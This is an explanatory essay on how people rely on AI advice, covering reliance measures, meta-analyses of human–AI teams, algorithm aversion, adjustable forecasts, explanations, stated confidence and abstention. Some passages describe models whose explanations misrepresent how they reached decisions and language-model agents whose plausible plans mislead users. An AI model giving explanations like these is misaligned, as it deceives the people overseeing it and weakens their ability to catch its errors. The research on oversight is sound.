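Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the machine's answers and makes the final decisions.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Working alone, the machine gets 80 of the 100 cases right and the person gets 70. They agree on 70 cases. These include the 10 that both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. There is a choice to make only in the 30 cases where they disagree.

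Take a person who cannot tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones and sides with it in a share *a* of the disagreements. That person collects the 60 shared right answers, a share *a* of the 20 that only the machine got right, and the remaining share of the 10 that only the person got right:

accuracy = 60 + 20a + 10(1 − a) = 70 + 10a

A persuasion campaign that raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 75 to 79. Full acceptance would lift it to 80, the machine's own accuracy, which is the most that persuasion could achieve.

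Someone with some ability to tell the cases apart might side with the machine in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. They would take 16 of the machine's 20 correct answers and keep 8 of their own 10, for a score of 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. They would side with the machine in 18 of the 30 disagreements, or 60%. That is much less often than the persuaded user, and they would make five fewer mistakes.

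The machine can become less accurate than the person when conditions change. A hospital might start receiving a different mix of patients, or see a new illness that is missing from the machine's training records. If the 20 and the 10 swap places, so that only the machine is right on 10 cases and only the person is right on 20, the accuracy of someone who cannot tell the cases apart becomes 80 − 10a.

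| How the person treats disagreements | Accuracy before the swap | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the machine in half, at random | 75 | 75 |
| Sides with the machine in 90%, at random | 79 | 71 |
| Always sides with the machine | 80 | 70 |
| Sides with it on 80% of its good answers and 20% of its bad ones | 84 | 84 |

The campaign, which had raised scores by four points, now lowers them by four. The discerning user still scores 84 because they side with the machine in only 12 disagreements instead of 18, even though nobody has told them that it has become less reliable. This optimistically assumes that they judge the machine as well after the change as they did before. A nurse who has learned to spot the machine's mistakes in one kind of patient may miss them in another.

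Guo and colleagues' method separates the remaining errors into what they call reliance loss and discrimination loss. Before the swap, a perfect judge would side with the machine in exactly the 20 disagreements where it is right and score 90. Someone limited to 18 acceptances could score at most 88, if all 18 were correct answers. The discerning user's six-point shortfall consists of two points of reliance loss, from accepting slightly too few answers, and four points of discrimination loss, from accepting the wrong ones.

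Researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept more of the AI's answers than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong answers, so persuading people to accept more or fewer answers overall would have achieved almost nothing.

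### What acceptance rates and trust questionnaires miss

A hospital's log records a final level for each patient and usually counts every match with the machine as an acceptance. In the 100 cases, this would raise both users' totals by including the 70 on which person and machine agreed from the start. The user persuaded to accept the machine's answer in 90% of disagreements would appear to accept 97 of its answers, and the discerning user 88. A manager reading the log would prefer the first user, who makes more mistakes.

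*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a better measure, which uses two numbers. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which the person switched when they were first wrong and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which the person stood firm when they were first right and the machine was wrong. Both would ideally be 1. The discerning user scores 0.8 and 0.8, while the persuaded user scores 0.9 and 0.1. A single acceptance figure hides the fact that persuasion raised the first number by lowering the second much more.

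An older method uses only the machine's answer and the final decision. It counts a person as overrelying whenever both are wrong, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided. In the example, before the swap, the machine is wrong 20 times and the discerning user ends up with the same wrong answer 12 times. The older method therefore gives an overreliance rate of 60%, although this user switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one only twice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used the older method and ten used the two-number one, so overreliance rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

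Raees and Papangelis also explain why questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring reliance. Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on what a person does case by case. People may rate a machine highly because it tends to agree with them, but that rating doesn't show how they behave when it disagrees. They may also distrust a machine and follow it anyway because they have little choice. A campaign that raises trust scores may therefore have no effect on decisions, or may change the wrong ones.

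Perfect scores on both numbers do not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, right 80% and 50% of the time, who work with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they use their own judgment when it is wrong. The first person still gets 82% of decisions right and the second only 55%. An evaluation therefore also has to report final accuracy, along with the accuracy of the person alone and the machine alone.

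The two-number measure, like weight of advice, requires people to give their own answer before they see the machine's. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 collected this first answer. A busy triage desk cannot do this for every patient, but for, say, one patient in twenty, a hospital could hide the machine's triage level until the nurse has entered one, and later compare both levels with what happened to the patient. Laboratory figures cannot replace such a sample, because 20 of the 22 experiments tested people without expertise in the task and seven used a simulated AI.

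### How people and machines have done together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). If accuracy had been all that mattered, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

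The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They did not test this, but it would explain why the people who could gain most from the machine are often the least able to spot its mistakes.

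The overall loss has reappeared in studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, after signs that it might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no average effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. For their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find, read and extract data from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better party (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the older figure, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features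 of those experiments may be responsible.

These averages come from experiments that mostly gave people little chance to learn when the machine errs. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Results with this feedback tended to be better, most clearly where the AI also explained its answers. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the uncertainty around it included zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could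 explain the better results. Still, participants who never find out which answers were right can hardly learn when to rely on the machine, as the discerning user of the 100 cases does.

### Experts at a quiz tournament

Expert quiz players have shown how well people can choose when to rely on AI if they know the subject and care about the result. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

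Delegation came up in the opening questions, which a moderator read aloud, starting with the hardest clues. Any player or agent could interrupt with an answer, but a wrong interruption lost points and shut the whole team out of the question. A team could mute an agent in advance to stop it answering for the rest of the game. One team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. Only someone who knew the questions in advance could have been sure of the best moment, so even very good judges would often have missed it.

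A team that answered an opening question correctly won a three-part follow-up. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more often than a hypothetical player who always picked the better of the two agents' answers (77.6%). Usually, when the AI is stronger, the result is the reverse. The question writers had looked for topics where people and machines have different weaknesses, which made teamwork unusually useful. Practice also helped teams choose between agents that disagreed, and the share of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

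Gor and colleagues report underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%. Underreliance means that the players were wrong, an agent had the right answer, and the players kept their own, which happened in about 39 of 998 cases. The players were usually unsure of their first answer, so they had little reason to defend it. When they were confident and wrong, they refused the right answer 16.9% of the time.

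The overreliance figure comes from 666 cases in which the players' first answer was right; in about 11 of them, the players switched to a wrong one. The figure makes the players look harder to mislead than they were, because the breakdown implies that in at least 359 of the 666 cases both agents gave the same right answer, so there was no bad advice to follow. In the 62 cases where neither agent supported the players' right answer, they abandoned it 12.9% of the time. The 998 and 666 cases cannot overlap, yet they add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the dataset, so the exact percentages need some caution.

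About half of the underreliance came from cases where one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players kept their own answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5%). Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The players' confidence seemed to matter, since they kept their answer in 17 of the 21 cases where they were confident and in 3 of the 10 where they were not.

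But keeping their answer was usually a good choice for the players when the agents were split. By the same breakdown, the players were right at least 183 times when only one agent agreed with them, compared with the 31 times when they were wrong and the dissenting agent was right. Under Fok and Weld's rule, a team that knew only that the vote was two to one should have kept its answer, so most of these 20 errors would count as reasonable decisions that turned out badly. To avoid them, the players would have needed some sign of which agent to believe on each question. The confidence scores helped little, because a score of 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another.

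### When it is best to accept everything

Machines are now so much better than people at some tasks that accepting every answer may work better than trying to judge which ones to accept. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done far better by copying its answers. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always accepting its answer did nearly as well as the best possible combination of its answers and theirs.

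The 100 cases show when this holds. Let M be the number of cases that only the machine gets right and H the number that only the person gets right. The person sides with the machine on a share *h* of the first group and a share *f* of the second. Choosing case by case beats accepting everything only if

H(1 − f) > M(1 − h)

The left side counts the machine's mistakes that the person corrects, and the right side counts its good answers that the person spoils. The discerning user corrects 8 and spoils 4, scoring four points more than the machine. Suppose instead that M is 30 and H is 2, with 60 cases that both get right. The same user corrects 1.6 mistakes on average and spoils 6 good answers, scoring 85.6, while accepting every answer scores 90. To beat 90 while making the same share of corrections, this user would have to recognise about 95% of the machine's good answers. Few people who are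 right only 62% of the time on their own could do that.

A large gap in accuracy doesn't quite settle whether to accept the machine's answer, because the person and the machine may make different mistakes. Steyvers and Kumar explain that adding the less accurate one's judgment can still improve on the more accurate one's alone, if their errors are independent enough for the size of the gap. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. An organisation can sometimes get this benefit without persuading anyone to change their mind, by combining independent answers with a fixed formula.

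The machine also has to be better for the cases in question. A machine that is better on average may still be worse than the nurse for some patients, such as infants, and the hospital should then exclude that group from blanket acceptance. Such groups can be hard to guess, since current AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its demonstration tasks, and then let them bid for the chance to use it to win 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the error rate rose, but did not differ significantly by whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams. Participants took the error rate into account, but to choose case by case they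 would also have needed to learn which kinds of task the tool failed on.

If a hospital establishes that its nurses should accept every level within some range, persuading them to do so is odd. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved at all, unless for legal or ethical reasons. Fok and Weld consider it naive to think that someone who blindly trusts the machine is overseeing it. Letting the machine assign those levels itself would save the nurses' time and avoid giving the impression that somebody had checked each one.

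Either way, the hospital needs to keep collecting some independent judgements. After the swap in the 100 cases, blanket acceptance scores 70 instead of 80, but the logged acceptance rate is 100% both before and after. The hospital could discover that the nurses had become the better judges only by having them assess a sample of patients before seeing the machine's level, then comparing both judgements with the outcomes.

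## Letting people adjust or contribute to the machine's decision

People give up less control by accepting a machine's output if they can still change it. A hospital could let its nurses move the machine's estimate of a patient's risk up or down by a few points, or have the machine include the nurses' own estimates in its calculation. In several experiments, people accepted an imperfect machine more readily when they could influence its output in such ways. But their changes often make the output less accurate, so the method improves decisions only if the benefit of more people using the machine outweighs that loss of accuracy.

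### Small changes to a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who ran the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, tested the idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They and a statistical model based their predictions on the same nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of $5 for an average error within 5 percentiles, falling to nothing for an error above 25.

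The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. Three groups had to choose in advance between using the model's forecasts and making their own without seeing the model's. If they chose the model, the can't-change group had to use its forecasts unchanged, the adjust-by-10 group could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the change-10 group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number. The use-freely group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

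| Condition | Share choosing the model | Average change to its forecasts by people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Can't-change | 32% | None |
| Adjust-by-10 | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Change-10 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Use-freely | No choice offered | 8.2 percentiles |

The can't-change group made significantly larger errors than each of the other three. Its members were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model, and those who chose not to use it were much more likely to make very large errors.

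The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose it. When they could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and the differences among these three groups were not significant. On average, people moved forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, well below the limits. They seem to want some control, but the amount hardly mattered to them within this range.

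*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task. It asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. The average was 190 bikes, and the model was off by about 80. Of the people who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. The average error was 109.5 bikes in the first group and 128.3 in the second. A third group, who saw every prediction and could change it freely, had an average error of 100.0 bikes, not significantly different from the first group's.

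Bohlen and colleagues found it remarkable that 68 participants beat the model, 67 of whom had seen its predictions. They suggest that seeing the predictions helps people find and correct the model's mistakes. Luck could explain this result just as well. Someone who changed each prediction slightly at random would beat the model over 20 predictions nearly half the time. About 165 people could see and change the predictions, so random changes might have produced at least as many successes.

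People also prefer to have some control over forecasts made by another person. In a supplementary study with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%.

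### When wider use makes up for worse forecasts

Suppose an organisation lets its forecasters choose between a machine and their own judgement. Let *h* be the average error of people working alone, *m* the error of the untouched machine, and *a* the machine's error after people have adjusted it. A share p₀ of the forecasters choose the machine if it is fixed, and a larger share p₁ choose it if they can adjust it. The average error across all forecasters is then

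with a fixed machine: p₀m + (1 − p₀)h

with an adjustable machine: p₁a + (1 − p₁)h

The adjustable machine gives the better result if

a − m < (h − m) × (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

People lose accuracy when they adjust the machine's decisions. The largest loss the organisation can accept depends on how much more accurate the machine is than unaided people, and on how many more people use the machine because they can adjust it. The limit rises as either increases.

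The third study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* provides errors for this formula. After a round of practice on the maths-test task, people chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who used the model's forecasts unchanged missed by 18.2. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well, missing by 17.9, but those who could adjust them freely missed by 20.25. The model's lead over unaided people was therefore 24.5 − 18.2 = 6.3 percentiles. How much of that lead can acceptably be lost to adjustments depends on how many people choose to use the model.

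| Share using a fixed machine | Share using an adjustable machine | Accuracy that adjustments can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (first study) | 76% | 3.6 percentiles |
| 47% (second study) | 71% | 2.1 percentiles |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 95% | 0.3 percentiles |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 100% | None |

Free adjustment added about 2.05 percentiles of error. At the second study's rates of uptake, this almost exactly cancels the benefit of wider use, so the average error is 21.5 whether the machine is fixed or freely adjustable. Capping adjustments at 10 percentiles lowers it to 19.8. These calculations are only a guide, because people in the third study chose their own method, so the errors partly reflect who chose which method. They also assume that free adjustment attracts as many users as capped adjustment does.

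An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports an experiment in which unlimited changes did cancel the benefit. In it, 1,040 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers with the help of a model. Letting people change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount raised uptake from 47% to 77%, but their errors were no smaller than those of people given a fixed model. Letting people change every forecast by up to five ranks raised uptake almost as much, to 75%. Their errors were somewhat smaller than with the fixed model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

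An organisation that can require people to use the machine does better still in tasks like these, since everyone would then miss by 18.2 percentiles. The argument for letting people adjust the machine's decisions depends on their being free to refuse it, as a nurse is when the machine only advises. Where nearly everyone already uses the machine, allowing adjustments can win over few new users, and even a small loss of accuracy outweighs that gain.

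### Whether people correct the right errors

An average doesn't show which forecasts people change. A person who corrects the worst forecasts and leaves the good ones alone improves on the machine, and many organisations want this when they ask a human to monitor it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people do this, using the same maths-test task with 292 participants in Switzerland. Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive estimates from the statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected estimates that were almost identical across the two sources, and they told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group delegated the forecast to the chosen source, while the other saw each estimate already filled in and could change it as much as they liked.

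Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they delegated the forecast and about 73% of the time when they could adjust it. Choosing the model more often did not improve accuracy, because both sources were equally good, and the adjustments raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants who could adjust still reported more confidence in their forecasts, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who delegated.

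The monitors changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving them all. But they were slightly less likely to change estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off (60%) than more accurate ones (64%), and the changes they made to those worse estimates were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Even a change in the right direction would usually have left most of a large error uncorrected.

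The participants were not much to blame for this failure. An estimate was far off when a student had done much better or worse than the nine facts suggested, and the participants had only those facts and received no feedback during the task. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That is sound for monitors who have only the same information as the machine, but a nurse who can see that a patient is grey and breathless is better placed to catch an error.

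People may also fail to notice that a machine is poor overall. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021), in *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, had people forecast stock prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which they could follow or change. On average, participants relied on a high-performing algorithm and a low-performing one to about the same extent. Experienced participants relied less on either algorithm. An organisation could therefore win acceptance for a bad machine about as easily as for a good one by letting staff adjust its decisions, and their adjustments might not show that the machine was bad.

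### Real and token control

People have only token control over a machine's decision if the changes they can make are too small to matter. A cap on changes limits both the help and the harm a person can do. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles cannot change its error by more than 2 percentiles, so a model that misses by 17.5 on average would still miss by at least 15.5 if someone adjusted every forecast perfectly. A cap of 10 percentiles could in principle let people remove more than half the error. Almost the same number of people chose to use the model under each cap, so token control can raise acceptance about as well as real control.

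The researchers welcomed this finding. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey explained that people usually make the model worse when they change it, so ideally they should get only as much control as it takes to win them over. This makes sense if people know nothing the machine doesn't. It also means that people will accept the model whether or not they can do anything about a bad forecast, and an organisation that lets them think they can when they can't may be deceiving them.

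When people do have extra information, a tight cap on changes can keep them from making full use of it. Suppose the triage machine assigns level 4 to the grey, breathless patient, who needs level 1, and the hospital lets nurses move any patient by one level. The nurse can get the patient only to level 3. The same allowance could also do a lot of harm if a nurse wrongly moves a patient from level 2 to level 3, because one step on a five-level triage scale matters more than a small change to a percentile forecast. A hospital might do better to limit changes in routine cases and let a nurse override the machine completely after recording a sign that the machine had no data on. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information the algorithm lacks.

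Simmons suggested in the same interview that people would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if there were some difficult, unusual way to take over, even one that nobody had ever needed. Such a control is real, however rarely anyone uses it, if the passenger could reach it in time and it would work in an emergency; otherwise it is token.

A field experiment in Peru suggests that human discretion can be worth keeping. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place at the country's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which case. Some analysts were randomly chosen to receive a list of cases from an algorithm, while others received a list from a manager. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, probably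 because the managers had useful knowledge about their analysts that the algorithm lacked. Separately, adding suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases raised timely completion by about 4 points. Managers could not adjust the algorithm's lists, so the experiment did not test whether combining the two would work better than managers alone.

### Contributing to how the machine works

Changing a forecast after the machine has made it is a form of outcome control. People can also have process control, a say in how the machine is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared the two with participants from two online platforms. Letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced their aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving them both outcome and process control worked no better than giving them one. They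 only partly replicated the earlier findings on outcome control, so the effect is less certain than the maths-test and bike results suggest.

People may also be fairly good at choosing a model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews evidence from business forecasting that letting users choose the model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter the forecasts afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. This gives process control an advantage where later adjustments make forecasts worse, because people give their input before the machine produces a forecast.

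A third option is to include people's own forecasts in the algorithm's input. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tried this with a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. An algorithm recommended which products to stock in each machine and updated its recommendations each week based on sales. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers mostly ignored the advice even though they had incentives to increase sales. They were somewhat more willing to follow it when the algorithm incorporated their forecasts.

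An algorithm can use a person's forecast as its starting estimate. Say a worker expects a drink to sell 40 cans a week, and the algorithm gives this forecast the same weight as four weeks of sales data. If the drink actually sells 20 a week, the estimate after four weeks is (4 × 40 + 4 × 20) / 8 = 30 cans, and after 36 weeks it is (4 × 40 + 36 × 20) / 40 = 22. The worker's knowledge counts most at the start, when there is little sales data, and a bad forecast does less harm as data accumulate. If people can instead adjust each of the algorithm's forecasts up to a cap, they can make the same mistake every week.

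The workers' main complaint, according to a summary by HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong, was that following the advice meant extra work. Letting workers contribute to the forecast does not make it any quicker to drive to a vending machine and swap the bottles. A second summary by HKUST (2023) adds that workers with higher "regret" followed the algorithm more. In research on such algorithms, regret usually means the sales lost through imperfect choices. Incorporating workers' forecasts helped more among those with lower regret and more experience. If regret has its usual meaning here, the method worked best on the people whose forecasts were most valuable. These comparisons rely on existing differences between workers rather than random assignment, so something else about the workers may explain the results.

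### Whether acceptance lasts

Most of these experiments measured a single choice, made before people had used the machine. In the third study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 818 people first made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, then learned how far off they had been. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them unchanged, and limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles did not reduce their satisfaction. They were also more likely to choose the unadjusted model for the next round (30% versus 12%). Part of this gap may be because people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, and so had seen only the model's errors.

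Massey, who advised graduate schools that used a model to rank applicants, described a similar drift there. Admissions staff were sceptical at first and changed the ranking, but over time they came to use it almost unaltered. This is an anecdote, and staff would have accepted the ranking more often whether they had learned that their changes didn't help or had just stopped looking closely.

Experience can also reduce acceptance. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play five pricing games in pairs, each person running a firm that competed on price for simulated customers. One group set prices themselves. A second could hand all their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could do the same but override the algorithm's price in any round. People adopted the algorithm more often when they could override it, but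 adoption fell over the five games whether or not they could.

Overriding the algorithm helped cause the decline. The algorithm charged 4, the highest price customers would pay, as long as both firms did, and responded to any lower price by charging 1 for one round. Two firms using it would each earn 4 × 30 = 120 a round. A player who overrode it and charged 3 took all the customers and earned 180, but then both firms charged 1 in the next round and earned 30 each. Over the two rounds, the player made 210 instead of 240. The power to override the algorithm had made people willing to adopt it, but it was profitable only if they left it alone. By the final game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. The firms earned less as a result, but their customers paid less than they would have if everyone had accepted the machine's decisions.

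## Explanations, stated confidence and other ways of presenting the decision

An organisation that doesn't want its staff to adjust a machine's output can still change how it presents that output. Nurses can see the same triage level by itself, with reasons, with a probability, as a default, or in a conversation. A display that makes every level more appealing will lead them to accept more wrong levels as well as more right ones. A better display would help them see which levels are wrong.

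### Explanations

People may be more willing to use a machine if they can follow its reasoning, and they may catch an error if the reasoning doesn't fit the case. A nurse who reads that the machine chose level 4 because the patient's vital signs were normal can tell that it didn't take the patient's grey skin into account.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether explanations make people more likely to accept a machine's advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple model whose workings they could see than a complex one whose workings they couldn't. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations did make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

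The bike-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, which found that people prefer a model they can adjust, also tested explanations. The model added up a separate contribution from each of six inputs:

prediction = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + … + f₆(time of day)

About half the participants saw a graph of each contribution before they made any predictions. The graphs might show, for example, that the model starts from 190, adds 150 for the evening rush hour and subtracts 60 for rain, to predict 280 bikes (these numbers are invented).

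Among people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of the 97 who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of the 83 who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

The average error was 108.8 bikes with the graphs and 115.9 without them. People who saw the graphs did slightly better whether the model was fixed, adjustable within limits or freely adjustable, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of such a small effect would need 1,289 people. They also note that the graphs described the model in general. Someone who knows how rain affects the model's predictions still has to work out whether the one for a wet public holiday is too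 high.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely pairs of speed daters were to want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Some got no explanation, some saw which facts most affected the model's estimates overall, and some saw which facts most affected its estimate for that couple. Some people in each group also learned the real outcome after each answer.

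Neither kind of explanation reliably raised the weight of advice. Telling people the outcomes did, but it improved their accuracy only a little. Ahn and colleagues found that this feedback sometimes led people to overshoot the AI's estimate and sometimes to move away from it. A person who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 70% has a weight of advice of 1.5. That counts as heavy reliance, but if 60% was the best estimate, the person's answer is 10 points too high.

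People who adopted the AI's estimate and then learned that their own first guess was closer often went against the AI on later couples. A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a probability estimate. If an AI correctly gives ten couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three of them still won't want one.

**Misleading explanations.** An explanation can also lead people to trust a machine they shouldn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that this can happen when an explanation matches a model's outputs but misrepresents how the model reached them. For example, a model might turn down loan applicants because of their race. An explanation that mentions only their postcodes could still match nearly all of the model's decisions, because race and postcode often go together. Checking the explanation against the decisions might therefore not reveal that the model used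 race.

Language models write their own explanations, which can read well even when the answer is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use language-model agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. People who could take part in both stages were able to repair poor plans and fix errors along the way. But taking part did not make their trust match the results any better, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort, left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks led them to make the plan worse.

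A person can at least compare the steps in an agent's plan with what the agent then does. They cannot check a rationale for a single answer this way, and the rationale may have little to do with how the machine reached the answer.

### Stated confidence and declining to advise

A machine can also show how likely its answer is to be right. This helps if the figure is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. Suppose a machine answers 200 questions. It marks 100 answers "95%" and gets 95 of them right, and it marks the other 100 "65%" and gets 65 right. A person who is right 70% of the time on both sets should accept the answers marked 95% and use their own judgement for the rest. They would get 95 + 70 = 165 right, five more than the machine.

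This person defers to the machine on only half the questions, so an honest confidence display can improve decisions by lowering acceptance. A supervisor who only wanted more acceptance might prefer a machine that marked every answer "95%". The person then couldn't tell the good answers from the doubtful ones, and could do no better than accept them all and get 160 right.

According to Ahn and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people trusted a model more when its stated confidence was higher, although its stated accuracy and the accuracy they had observed mattered more. Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that helping people to calibrate their trust was not enough to improve their decisions. One likely reason is that a warning about a doubtful answer helps only someone who has a better answer. If the person in the example were right only 60% of the time, they should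 accept even the answers marked "65%".

A machine can also give no answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 people worked through eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card or managing debts. For each problem they picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four problems. Everyone got advice on the last two problems, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

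| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The rise among the self-rated experts differed significantly from the fall among everyone else, though the fall was not significant by itself. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' acceptance. When their first choice was poor, experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (56.7% with constant advice, 60.6% with abstention). Afterwards, the rates were 41.4% with constant advice and 67.2% with abstention.

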